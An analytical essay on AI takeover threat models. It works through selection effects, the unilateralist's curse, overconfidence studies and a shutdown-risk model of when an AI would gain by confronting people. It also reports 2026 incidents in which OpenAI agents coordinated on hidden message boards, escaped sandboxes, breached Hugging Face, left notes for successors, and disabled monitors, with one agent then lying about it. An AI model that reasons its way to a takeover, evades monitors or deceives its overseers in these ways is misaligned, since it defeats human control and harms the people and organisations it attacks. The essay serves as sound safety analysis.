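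The reckless systems are worse on average and make up only a tenth of the population, but they produce nearly all of the most extreme results. A developer who copied only systems with results above 5 would mostly copy reckless ones. In the next round, the copies would do worse on average than the careful systems the developer discarded. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking, the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and then fall.

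Developers can often avoid this mistake by testing a system again, because luck doesn't repeat reliably, but they can't rerun a takeover attempt. Correctly predicting that a long shot will work is also weak evidence of good judgement. Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability.

This objection is a strong argument against the claim that a system which took over must have been highly competent, but it gives people little reason to feel safe, because a lucky takeover could be as permanent as a skilful one. The feedback in Denrell and Liu's model could also operate during a takeover. A system that gained some money or computing power early by luck could use it to gain more, so a little luck might make up for a lack of skill.

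### What an outlier may still lack

Nobody has selected the best system for takeovers, so the system that leads on ordinary tests may not be the one with the most relevant skill. Suppose the correlation between test scores and the untested skill is 0.3, as in the earlier example about programming. The system with the highest test score out of 1,000 would then be, on average, only 0.3 × 3.24 = 0.97 standard deviations above the mean in the untested skill. Another system might be far better at it, but developers would have no reason to give that system more copies, computing power or access than the rest. (A less capable system might also act before either of them.)

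A takeover probably requires several skills, and few systems would be outliers in all of them. If three skills were unrelated, only one system in a million would be in the top 1% for all three. Skills in AI models tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but being the best at hacking still wouldn't make a system the best at persuading officials.

Even the most capable system may fall well short of what a takeover requires. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 2.72 metres tall, and no realistic increase in the number of people would produce someone 5 metres tall. If a takeover is similarly far beyond today's systems, running many more of them won't produce one that can do it, though building better models might.

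## Whether the first system to act is capable or overconfident

The most capable of a thousand AI systems may not be the first to attempt a takeover. A system that weighs its chances acts when they look good enough, which could be because it is very skilled or because it overestimates its abilities. If overestimation is the usual reason, the argument about outliers is somewhat weaker, because a less capable system would act before the most capable one was ready.

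### When any one of many can act

When each of many agents can act alone, the one that acts tends to be the one that most overrates the act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and illustrate it with the case of Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia. In 1859 Austin had a dozen or two wild rabbits sent from England so that he could hunt them. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin thought the rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

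In their model, each of $N$ agents estimates the value of an act. The estimate is the true value $V$ plus a random error, which is independent of the other agents' errors, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is below $x$, the chance that at least one agent acts is

$$1 - F(-V)^N$$

Suppose the errors in the agents' estimates follow a normal distribution, and the act's true value is one standard deviation of error below zero. Each agent then has a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile. The chance that at least one agent thinks so is 58% with five agents and 82% with ten. If the true value is three standard deviations below zero, a single agent would almost never make the mistake, but there is still a 74% chance that at least one of a thousand agents does. The agents' estimates are too low as often as too high, but the highest estimate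 alone determines whether any agent acts.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that all the agents want the same good outcome and differ only in their estimates. An AI system attempting a takeover would more likely be pursuing its own goals. The arithmetic still applies if $V$ stands for the value of an attempt to whichever system makes it. The same effect occurs among self-interested bidders in auctions, where the winner is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

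Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. Agents that can act alone could do something similar without communicating, by asking how good the act would probably be if their own estimate were the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious they should be when good and bad acts are equally common and the true values vary as much as the errors do. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1. For four agents and the bad act in the example, this reduces the chance that someone acts from 50% to 9%. If the act were as good as this one is bad, the chance that someone took it would still be 94%.

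So a sufficiently rational system could treat the inaction of others as evidence that a takeover is harder than it looks. But it would have to know roughly how many others could have tried and why they had not. If most of them never wanted to take over, their inaction is not evidence about the odds of success. The correction also depends on every system making it. If one of the four agents ignores it and acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of a mistake rises back to 21%.

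Being the first to act doesn't prove that an agent is wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede the historical record doesn't support their rule against acting alone.

### How early the first attack would come

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal (2024), applies similar reasoning to takeovers. The title refers to a video-game player who charged into battle while his team was still planning. In its simplest simulation, a thousand AI systems secretly plan to take over, and each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for, say, an 80% chance of winning. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates average 10 years with a standard deviation of 2, so most systems are roughly right. But the system with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years. With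 ten systems, the most common time is about 7.5 years. The first attack has a reasonable chance of not being premature only when there are just three systems.

We can check these results with the figures for the best of many systems. The lowest of 1,000 independent estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 10 − 3.24 × 2 = 3.5 years. (The average is a little earlier than the most common time because a few first attacks come very early.)

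The simulation assumes that the systems' errors are independent, which is doubtful when many of the systems are copies of one model or learned from much the same text. The table therefore includes a case in which the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.9.

| Number of systems | Average first attack, independent errors | Chance that none attacks early | Average first attack, correlation of 0.9 | Chance that none attacks early |
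|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years | 13% | 9.5 years | 39% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% | 9.0 years | 31% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | almost 0 | 8.0 years | 14% |

Shared errors remove most of the effect. They also make the timing of the first attack harder to predict, because a shared error moves every estimate in the same direction. Among 1,000 systems with independent errors, the first attack nearly always comes after 2 to 5 years. With a correlation of 0.9, it could easily come after 4 to 12 years. The study of numerical estimates described earlier found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, and at that level the first attack comes after 5.9 years on average.

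The simulation doesn't specify how much a system loses by attacking early. Suppose an attack after 8 years of preparation has a 50% chance of success, and each year less halves the odds. An attack after 3.5 years would then have about a 4% chance. Whether the first attempt is a serious threat or nearly hopeless could therefore depend on the assumption about correlation.

In another simulation, developers release systems over five years. During that time, the preparation a system needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of systems' estimates of that need falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a system that had prepared for 7.6 years less than it needed to. The early systems make the least accurate estimates, and they can start preparing before later systems are released.

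A slower version gave the opposite result. It spread the releases over 50 years and started with systems that needed 100 years of preparation. Even the most overconfident early systems planned to prepare for decades, and a well-prepared later system attacked before they did. When titotal reduced the 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. So a failed first attempt is not guaranteed, particularly if AI improves quickly while a takeover still looks very hard to the early systems. A sudden jump in ability could also produce a system that succeeds before any weaker one has tried, although titotal thinks this is very unlikely.

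These simulations include only systems that want to take over, which may be a small fraction of those that exist. If only one system wants to, no other will act before it, and it is as likely to prepare for too long as for too short a time. titotal describes the simulations as illustrative and warns against reading them as predictions.

### Skilled and overconfident at once

All the systems in titotal's basic simulation need the same amount of preparation, so it can't show whether the first to act would also be unusually capable. For that, we can let skill vary too. Suppose each system's rating of itself is its true skill plus some noise:

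$$r_i = s_i + e_i$$

Skill has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed and independent, and the best of $N$ systems is on average $m_N$ above the mean, then the average skill of the system with the highest self-rating is

$$\frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

For 1,000 systems, $m_N$ is 3.24. If the noise varies as much as skill does, the highest self-rater's skill averages 2.29. The average is 2.90 if the noise varies half as much as skill, and 1.45 if it varies twice as much.

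Therefore, if the system with the highest self-rating acts first, it is likely to be both capable and overconfident. With equal noise, it is more capable than about 99% of the others, but it rates itself at 4.58 on average, which is twice as far above average as it really is.

The danger from the first system to act depends on how hard a takeover is. If a skill of 2 were enough, that system would probably succeed, overconfident or not. In the earlier example, a takeover requires a skill of 4, and for every system that is that good, about 74 rate themselves that highly. Among 1,000 systems, the highest self-rating would on average be high enough for a takeover, but the system that gave it would have only about a 1% chance of being that skilled.

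The result changes if systems know that their self-ratings are noisy. If the noise varies as much as skill does, a system's best guess at its own skill is half of its self-rating, so one that rated itself at 4.58 would estimate its skill at about 2.3 and wait. The system with the highest self-rating would still have the highest corrected estimate, but it would no longer overrate itself on average. If the noise were larger in less capable systems, more of the highest self-ratings would come from systems with little skill.

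### What models know about their own chances

Experiments can partly show whether AI systems would make this correction. Researchers have begun to test, mostly on programming tasks, whether language models can predict their own success.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, each taking up to about 15 minutes. They then asked another copy of each model to look at that model's finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct.

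| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If a system had a bias like this about takeovers and waited until it estimated an 80% chance of success, it might act when its real chance was nearer 25%.

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random, a useless forecaster gives the success the higher estimate half the time. The three models did so between 51% and 58% of the time when estimating after the work was done. They did so between 53% and 64% of the time when the copies had seen only the task and the existing code, although the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing plausible-looking work raised the models' estimates. Writing a detailed takeover plan might likewise raise a system's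 estimate of its chance of success.

Doubts that appeared partway through the work were little help in predicting failure. When copies of Claude Opus 4.5 judged unfinished attempts, their average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below the true success rate. It fell by about as much for attempts that succeeded as for attempts that failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly reports that early signs of uncertainty could not predict failure in long research tasks.

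Asking the copies to look for faults helped more, reducing the share of failed tasks given an estimate of 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, it lowered every estimate by a similar amount without making the model better at telling good work from bad.

The study also bears on whether errors are independent. In 87% of cases, the three models, which come from different companies, agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Some of this agreement is automatic, since models that nearly always predict success will nearly always agree. But shared overconfidence would undermine the reassuring results in the table of first attacks, because the table assumes that the estimates are right on average. If every system underestimates the difficulty, a high correlation only shows that they share the same error.

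Predicting success matters most when failure carries a penalty. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if it succeeded and losing a dollar if it failed. The model could solve the tasks half the time, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Even after repeated failures, every model overestimated its chances.

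Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances. Several models were also cautious, declining many more contracts when their confidence dropped slightly. This suggests that a model with an inflated estimate might act on it, but that some models would take a risk only if their estimated chances left a good margin. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge currently limits several dangers from misaligned AI, and warn that self-knowledge could improve quickly. In their tests, more capable models were not generally better at predicting their success, although successive Claude models improved on single-step tasks. On longer tasks, several models became more overconfident as they worked.

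All of these models are older than the leading systems of October 2026. For newer models, there is some evidence about a different kind of prediction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 how long tasks would take them. The models mostly overestimated, whereas people tend to underestimate. Overestimating is the safer error for a system planning a takeover, since it would lead to more preparation. But only a large bias would cancel the effect of having many systems. If every estimate in titotal's basic simulation were 50% longer, the first attack among 1,000 systems would come at 5.3 years instead of 3.5, still far short of 10. The bias may also not carry over from an hour's programming to a ten-year plan.

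Self-prediction is something that developers have ordinary reasons to improve, because a customer wants to know when a system is likely to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the aim as a confidence $c_t$ at each step that matches the probability of eventual success, given everything that has happened so far:

$$c_t \approx P(\text{success} \mid h_t)$$

Models may contain useful information about their chances of success that they don't express. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted three small models' success more accurately from the models' internal activity than from signals in their output. Developers could use the internal signals to catch failures, or train models to report them. A better-calibrated system (one whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time) would be less likely to attempt a takeover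 too early. But a takeover would be a new kind of task, and good calibration on programming might not extend to it.

### Whether it pays to wait

A system that judges its chances correctly still has to decide when to act. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a similar problem for military surprises that work only once. For an AI, Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a simple model. The AI earns one unit of reward in every period in which it is running. It values a reward one period later at $\gamma$ times as much, and in each period there is a probability $p$ that people shut it down for good. At a one-time cost $C$, it can instead confront them and remove that risk. Confrontation is worthwhile if

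$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the right-hand side is 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown.

Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that the AI's losses from it never change. The AI therefore gains nothing by preparing, and it either acts immediately or never acts. Saklakov notes that waiting could make sense if it improved the chance of success or reduced the losses.

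We can add the possibility of failure. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, costs nothing in itself, and leads to permanent shutdown if it fails. For an AI with $\gamma = 0.99$, acting is better than never acting if $q$ is above these levels:

| Risk of shutdown per period | Lowest chance of success worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

An AI that feels secure would attempt a takeover only if it was very likely to win, while one that expects to be shut down soon has little to lose and might try even with poor odds. How competent an AI is when it acts therefore depends heavily on how it expects people to treat it.

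The same calculation shows when a system should wait for better odds. At a 60% chance of success and a 1% risk of shutdown, waiting one more period is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If the risk of shutdown is 10%, the chance has to rise by more than 6 points. A system at little risk of shutdown would therefore keep preparing until more preparation would barely improve its odds, while one at high risk would often act on an unfinished plan.

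The prospect of retraining or replacement gives a model a reason to act early, just as a risk of shutdown does. How much the model would lose depends on how different the new goals are from its own. If it expects its successors to have the same goals, it loses little by waiting, because a more capable successor can make the attempt instead.

Rival AI systems are another reason to hurry. Suppose a system must defeat humanity and then beat every other system with the same ambition, and that all these systems are equally likely to win. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of rivals grows by half, its overall chance rises by a third each year and it should wait. If its chance against humanity grows by half while the number of rivals doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year and its best option is to attack at once, however poor the odds. Weak systems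 that improve slowly would be under the most pressure to act early.

A first attempt could also set off others. If people respond to it with a general crackdown, the remaining systems may expect a much higher risk of shutdown. In the table, raising that risk from 1% to 50% lowers the minimum acceptable chance of success from 51% to 2%. Systems that had been waiting sensibly would then all have a reason to act immediately. In Saklakov's analysis of the human side, people who know that an AI would lose nothing by confronting them have a reason to shut it down first. An AI that expects this also has more reason to act early.

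Some goals could lead a system to accept very long odds even without a threat. titotal gives the example of a system that values a successful takeover so highly that it would act on a one in a million chance. titotal doubts that such extreme systems will exist but thinks milder versions are possible. A very cautious system would wait until it was almost certain of winning, so it would probably succeed even if it had somewhat overestimated its chances. But caution would prevent all premature attempts only if every system that wanted to take over were cautious.

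An AI could also pursue its goals without a takeover, by trading with people, asking for legal rights, or arguing openly for what it wants. If these options are any good, they give it a reason not to attempt a takeover, and that reason is stronger for a system whose attempt would probably fail.

### Whether systems could agree to hold back

If several systems want to take over, they could try to stop the most optimistic one from acting too soon. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the 2016 paper, points out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would remove the curse. Pooling everyone's estimates can work much better, but only if their errors differ. The table uses the earlier example of five agents and an act whose true value is one standard deviation below zero.

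| How the five decide | Chance of acting, independent errors | Chance of acting, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of them can act | 58% | 26% |
| One of them, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 15% |

Copies of one model would probably agree most easily, since they may have the same goals and can predict each other well, but they would gain the least from comparing estimates. Systems from different companies might correct each other's mistakes, but they would first have to find each other without alerting anyone, and each would have to trust the others not to attack alone. titotal adds that such an alliance might be easier for people to detect than a single plotter.

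The curse can also work in reverse against an alliance. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can spoil a plan. Suppose five systems have a plan whose value to them is positive and equal to one standard deviation of the error in their estimates of it. Each would report the plan to the authorities if it judged the plan a mistake. If their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them would report it.

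## Whether AI systems or their defenders learn more from failed attempts

Later AI systems could learn from a failed takeover attempt what to do differently, and people could learn what to guard against. If people learn more from each failure than the AI systems do, the next attempt is less likely to work, and the danger may fade even if the attempts continue. If the AI systems learn more, one of them will probably succeed eventually.

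### How the two kinds of learning combine

Suppose each failure multiplies the next attempt's chance of success by $k = a \times d$, where $a$ is the effect of what the AI systems learn (normally above 1) and $d$ is the effect of what the defenders learn (normally below 1). For example, if the AI systems' better plans raise the chance by 20% and the defenders' repairs cut it by a third, $k$ is 1.2 × 0.67 = 0.8.

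If the first attempt has a chance $p_1$, the chance that at least one attempt ever succeeds is

$$1-\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(1-p_1k^{\,n-1}\right)$$

When $k$ is below 1, this total can't exceed $p_1/(1-k)$. With a first chance of 1% and $k = 0.8$, it stays under 5% however many attempts there are.

| $k$ | Chance of a success in the first 20 attempts | Chance of a success ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
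| 0.9 | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 17% | 63% |
| 1 | 18% | approaches 100% |
| 1.1 | 44% | 100% |

*(First attempt: 1%.)*

We learn little about $k$ from a run of failures. The chance of twenty failures in a row is 95% if $k$ is 0.8 and 56% if $k$ is 1.1, so seeing them should less than double the odds we give to the safer value, 0.8, over 1.1.

The speed of repairs matters as much as their quality. Suppose each failure still raises the AI systems' chance of success by 20%, but the defenders make their repair only after every third failure. Three failures then multiply the chance by 1.2³ = 1.73, and the repair cuts it by a third, which leaves it 15% higher than before. The same repair made after every failure would lower the chance.

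General progress in AI also works against the defenders. If better models built for ordinary customers raise the chance of success by 30% between attempts, a $k$ of 0.8 becomes 1.04, even with no change in what either side learns from the failures. The value of $k$ may also rise over time, because defenders probably fix the easiest problems first and later repairs may achieve less. The total could then be well above the figures in the table.

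### Insurgents and armies

The nearest thing to a measurement of such a race comes from war. In *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity* (2011), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked at the days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. They described the gap between one such day and the next with a progress curve,

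$$T_n = T_1\, n^{-b}$$

where $T_1$ is the first gap and $T_n$ the $n$th. Factories often follow a similar curve, with the time needed to make each unit falling as workers gain experience. If the first gap is 100 days and $b$ is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the 25th is 20. If $b$ is negative, the gaps grow.

Johnson and colleagues explained the curve as a contest in which both sides adapt. If the army matches every improvement the insurgents make, $b$ is about zero, and if the insurgents improve faster than the army, the attacks come closer together. They also found that provinces with a longer gap between the first two attacks tended to have a higher $b$, which would let an army forecast the escalation from the first few attacks.

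Explanations other than learning are possible. Aaron Clauset and Kristian Gleditsch (2012) found that terrorist groups also attack more often as they gain experience, but attributed this mainly to the groups growing in size. The attacks didn't become deadlier with experience, though one might expect them to if the groups were getting better at each attack. The link between $T_1$ and $b$ may also come partly from how one fits the curve. If the first gap happens to be unusually long, the later ones will look short by comparison, and the fitted $b$ will be high even if nothing has changed.

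The comparison with a takeover is loose. An insurgent group that kills a soldier can attack again the next week, so it learns from successes as well as failures, and the curve measures how often it succeeds without counting failed attempts. The wide variation in $b$ between provinces in the same war is still relevant to takeovers, because a contest between attackers and defenders doesn't guarantee that either side learns faster.

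### Where the lessons could go

Published accounts are probably the slowest way for one AI system to learn from another. Training text includes news and technical reports about AI incidents, so a model that starts training next year may learn a lot about this year's failures, but only what people chose to publish, and only months later.

Agents that run at the same time can be much quicker if they find somewhere to leave notes for each other. This requires no training, and a later model can also use the notes if nobody has deleted them.

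Developers can also pass on lessons without meaning to. They may train a new model on transcripts of earlier models' actions. And if an attempt broke the rules but still scored well, ordinary training makes rule-breaking more likely. Lessons learned in these ways are stored in the model's weights, where they are much harder to remove than from a folder of notes.

A system could also study a failed attempt by simulating it, which works better for the software involved than for the people.

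People can also learn from failed attempts. A developer can fix the flaw that an AI system used, and if it reports the flaw to the software's maker, the software's other users benefit too. It can also retrain the model, which may change the model's behaviour in many situations at once. But if trainers penalise only the misbehaviour that their monitors catch, selection will favour misbehaviour that the monitors miss. With better monitoring, fewer attempts happen before the next repair. A pause prevents attempts while it lasts, but unless developers use the time to fix something, $k$ is the same when they start again.

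Governments usually learn later than developers because they depend on what companies tell them. But they can require every developer to apply what one has learned.

### What agents learned from each other in July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research,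 which also works on AI safety.)

This was not a takeover attempt. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they wanted to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

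The agents learned from each other quickly. About ten hours after one agent started the main board, it had little of its budget left, and a new agent appeared with the same task and far more time. The first agent sent the new one a file of its findings, and the new agent went on to assign work to hundreds of others. When an agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, another reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part.

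The agents also learned from failures. One agent volunteered to try something that might permanently crash its own environment and promised to report back, but it never did. Over the next ten minutes or so, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. An agent working alone could not have learned this, because the crash would have ended its run.

The grading is even closer to a one-shot takeover attempt, because an agent submits its answer once and then stops running, so it never sees how the scorer treats it. Several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had finished, though this couldn't help them and could have spoiled their own results. After about two days of mostly failed tries, one attempt revealed part of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used it to plan their own experiments.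 The group could therefore learn from repeated trials of something each agent did only once. Agents couldn't learn from failed takeover attempts in this way if people shut down the whole group after the first one.

The agents often learned the wrong lessons. They developed theories about why their environments sometimes restarted, and one predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence, but others soon showed that it was wrong. A more important error lasted for days. The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that they had a general way to cheat within four hours. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they feared, so they could simply have submitted their answers. *The Hugging Face incident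 and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that the whole operation did not improve their scores.

So a shared record can spread a mistake as easily as a discovery. In the model above, $a$ could even fall below 1 if later systems inherit a false explanation of why earlier ones failed.

### What survived the clean-up

OpenAI traces the first board, which predates the July one, to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May agents were using an internal software store to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. On 4 July their activity caused the store to fail. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the security holes it had found. The rebuilt store started on 6 July without any of the old messages, and security tests resumed the next day.

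On 8 July, just under two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had started a new board. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the first board existed, but that doesn't prove they remembered it. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent that founded the main board explored for about seven hours before it thought of leaving messages. Training may have given it a habit of looking for other agents more than any specific memory.

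There is better evidence that training rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In one of the training runs that led to the main model in the incident, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for such opportunities. Agents that were supposed to be separate also increasingly shared data. These were trials in the full sense, because success changed the model's later behaviour. They gave the model practice at breaking out of a test environment, but were of little use for the later stages of a takeover.

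Later agents could also use notes that earlier agents had left. The rebuild had removed one set of notes but none of the effects of training, and agents had since left a newer set. On 19 July, two weeks after the rebuild, a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access. It could continue their work even though its final training was different.

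### What developers changed

OpenAI had several chances to learn before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff looked into an ExploitGym run after a security alert and worked out that the agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the failure on 4 July, the people in charge of the response didn't know about the board or didn't see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of them "could" have led to an earlier response, while its shorter summary from the same day says "should". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* mocks the use of "could".

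OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, twelve days after the agents had regained internet access. It then stopped the ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Five days later, it ended all use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused one kind of training for its newest models, held back its largest planned training run, and reported the flaws to the maker of the software store.

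For the longer term, OpenAI put more barriers between its test environments and the internet. It also began automatically monitoring the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

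OpenAI says that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the test was a little easy, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind and a plan it has already studied is easier to catch than a new one.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had halted external security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

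### Whether it happened again

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got online from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed, and counts the two and a half hours from the alert. OpenAI paused training again. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's security upgrades since July had proved insufficient.

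This was still a large improvement on July. The time from an agent reaching the internet to OpenAI stopping it fell from twelve days to a few hours, and one agent can do less in that time than hundreds can in a week. OpenAI had clearly learned to notice this kind of failure but not to prevent it, and its response took several times longer than the 30 minutes it had set itself in August.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from OpenAI's own programming work in which AI agents disabled monitoring. On 3 October, an agent that had been told not to send messages on the office chat system took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. Three days later, OpenAI found that another agent had removed its monitor while copying code from a different project. The agent then told the programmer that it had not removed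 the monitor. In several other cases, OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

There is no evidence that the agents learned from the July attack to see monitors as enemies. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The cases are worrying even if the agents had no wish to hide anything, because OpenAI's response to the July attack depends heavily on monitoring.

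In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described one research model that had tried to get online and another that had tried to mislead AI graders with false notes.

We probably can't estimate $k$ from this evidence. Better monitors find incidents that nobody would have noticed in May, so the number of reports could rise while the number of incidents falls. The models also became more capable between July and October, and the later incidents did far less damage than the first. This pattern would fit both a $d$ well below 1 for the damage an escape does and a $k$ above 1 for the chance that some agent gets out. None of the agents was trying to take over, so even a good estimate would describe something other than takeover attempts.

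### Who sees the record, and who can act on it sooner

Developers are in the best position to learn from failed attempts because they hold the logs, but the logs help only if someone reads them. In July, the agents knew about the message board for weeks before the people responsible for security understood it. The record was enormous, with about 20 million files and directories in the part of the store that served as the main board.

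Nobody could read all the transcripts unaided, so Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. If defenders have to rely on AI systems to explain what AI systems did, $d$ depends on how trustworthy those systems are.

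Outsiders see much less. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the missed warnings and whether OpenAI's planned changes would work. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators say they noted any redactions that were important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR would like inquiries to also ask which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. A reader of the online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants outside investigators to have the kind of access that the American transport safety board has after a crash, by law if necessary.

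The public may never hear about some failures. In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The activity went back to mid-May. OpenAI had known about it but didn't disclose it because the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outsiders need to know about similar cases to judge how common a failure is and whether the repairs are working. OpenAI has since promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

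Public registers don't fill the gap yet. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has an AI incident monitor. Its entry for these events, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is an AI-generated summary based on press coverage. Another developer would learn from it that something had gone wrong, but very little about what to fix.

Within a single episode, the agents were much faster. They spread a discovery or a warning in minutes or hours, while OpenAI took eight days to get from the alert of 27 June to its first serious repair. But a developer, unlike the agents, can stop every copy of a model, delete its notes and refuse to train a successor on what it did. After that, the agents' speed doesn't matter. This works only while the developer controls all the copies, which is one reason escapes are more serious than the damage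 so far suggests.

Publishing the details of an attack helps both defenders and AI systems. OpenAI's report on the July attack is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91, and other companies can use them to check their own systems. Future models may also be trained on these reports. A developer can leave such documents out of its training data, but it can't make every other developer do the same.

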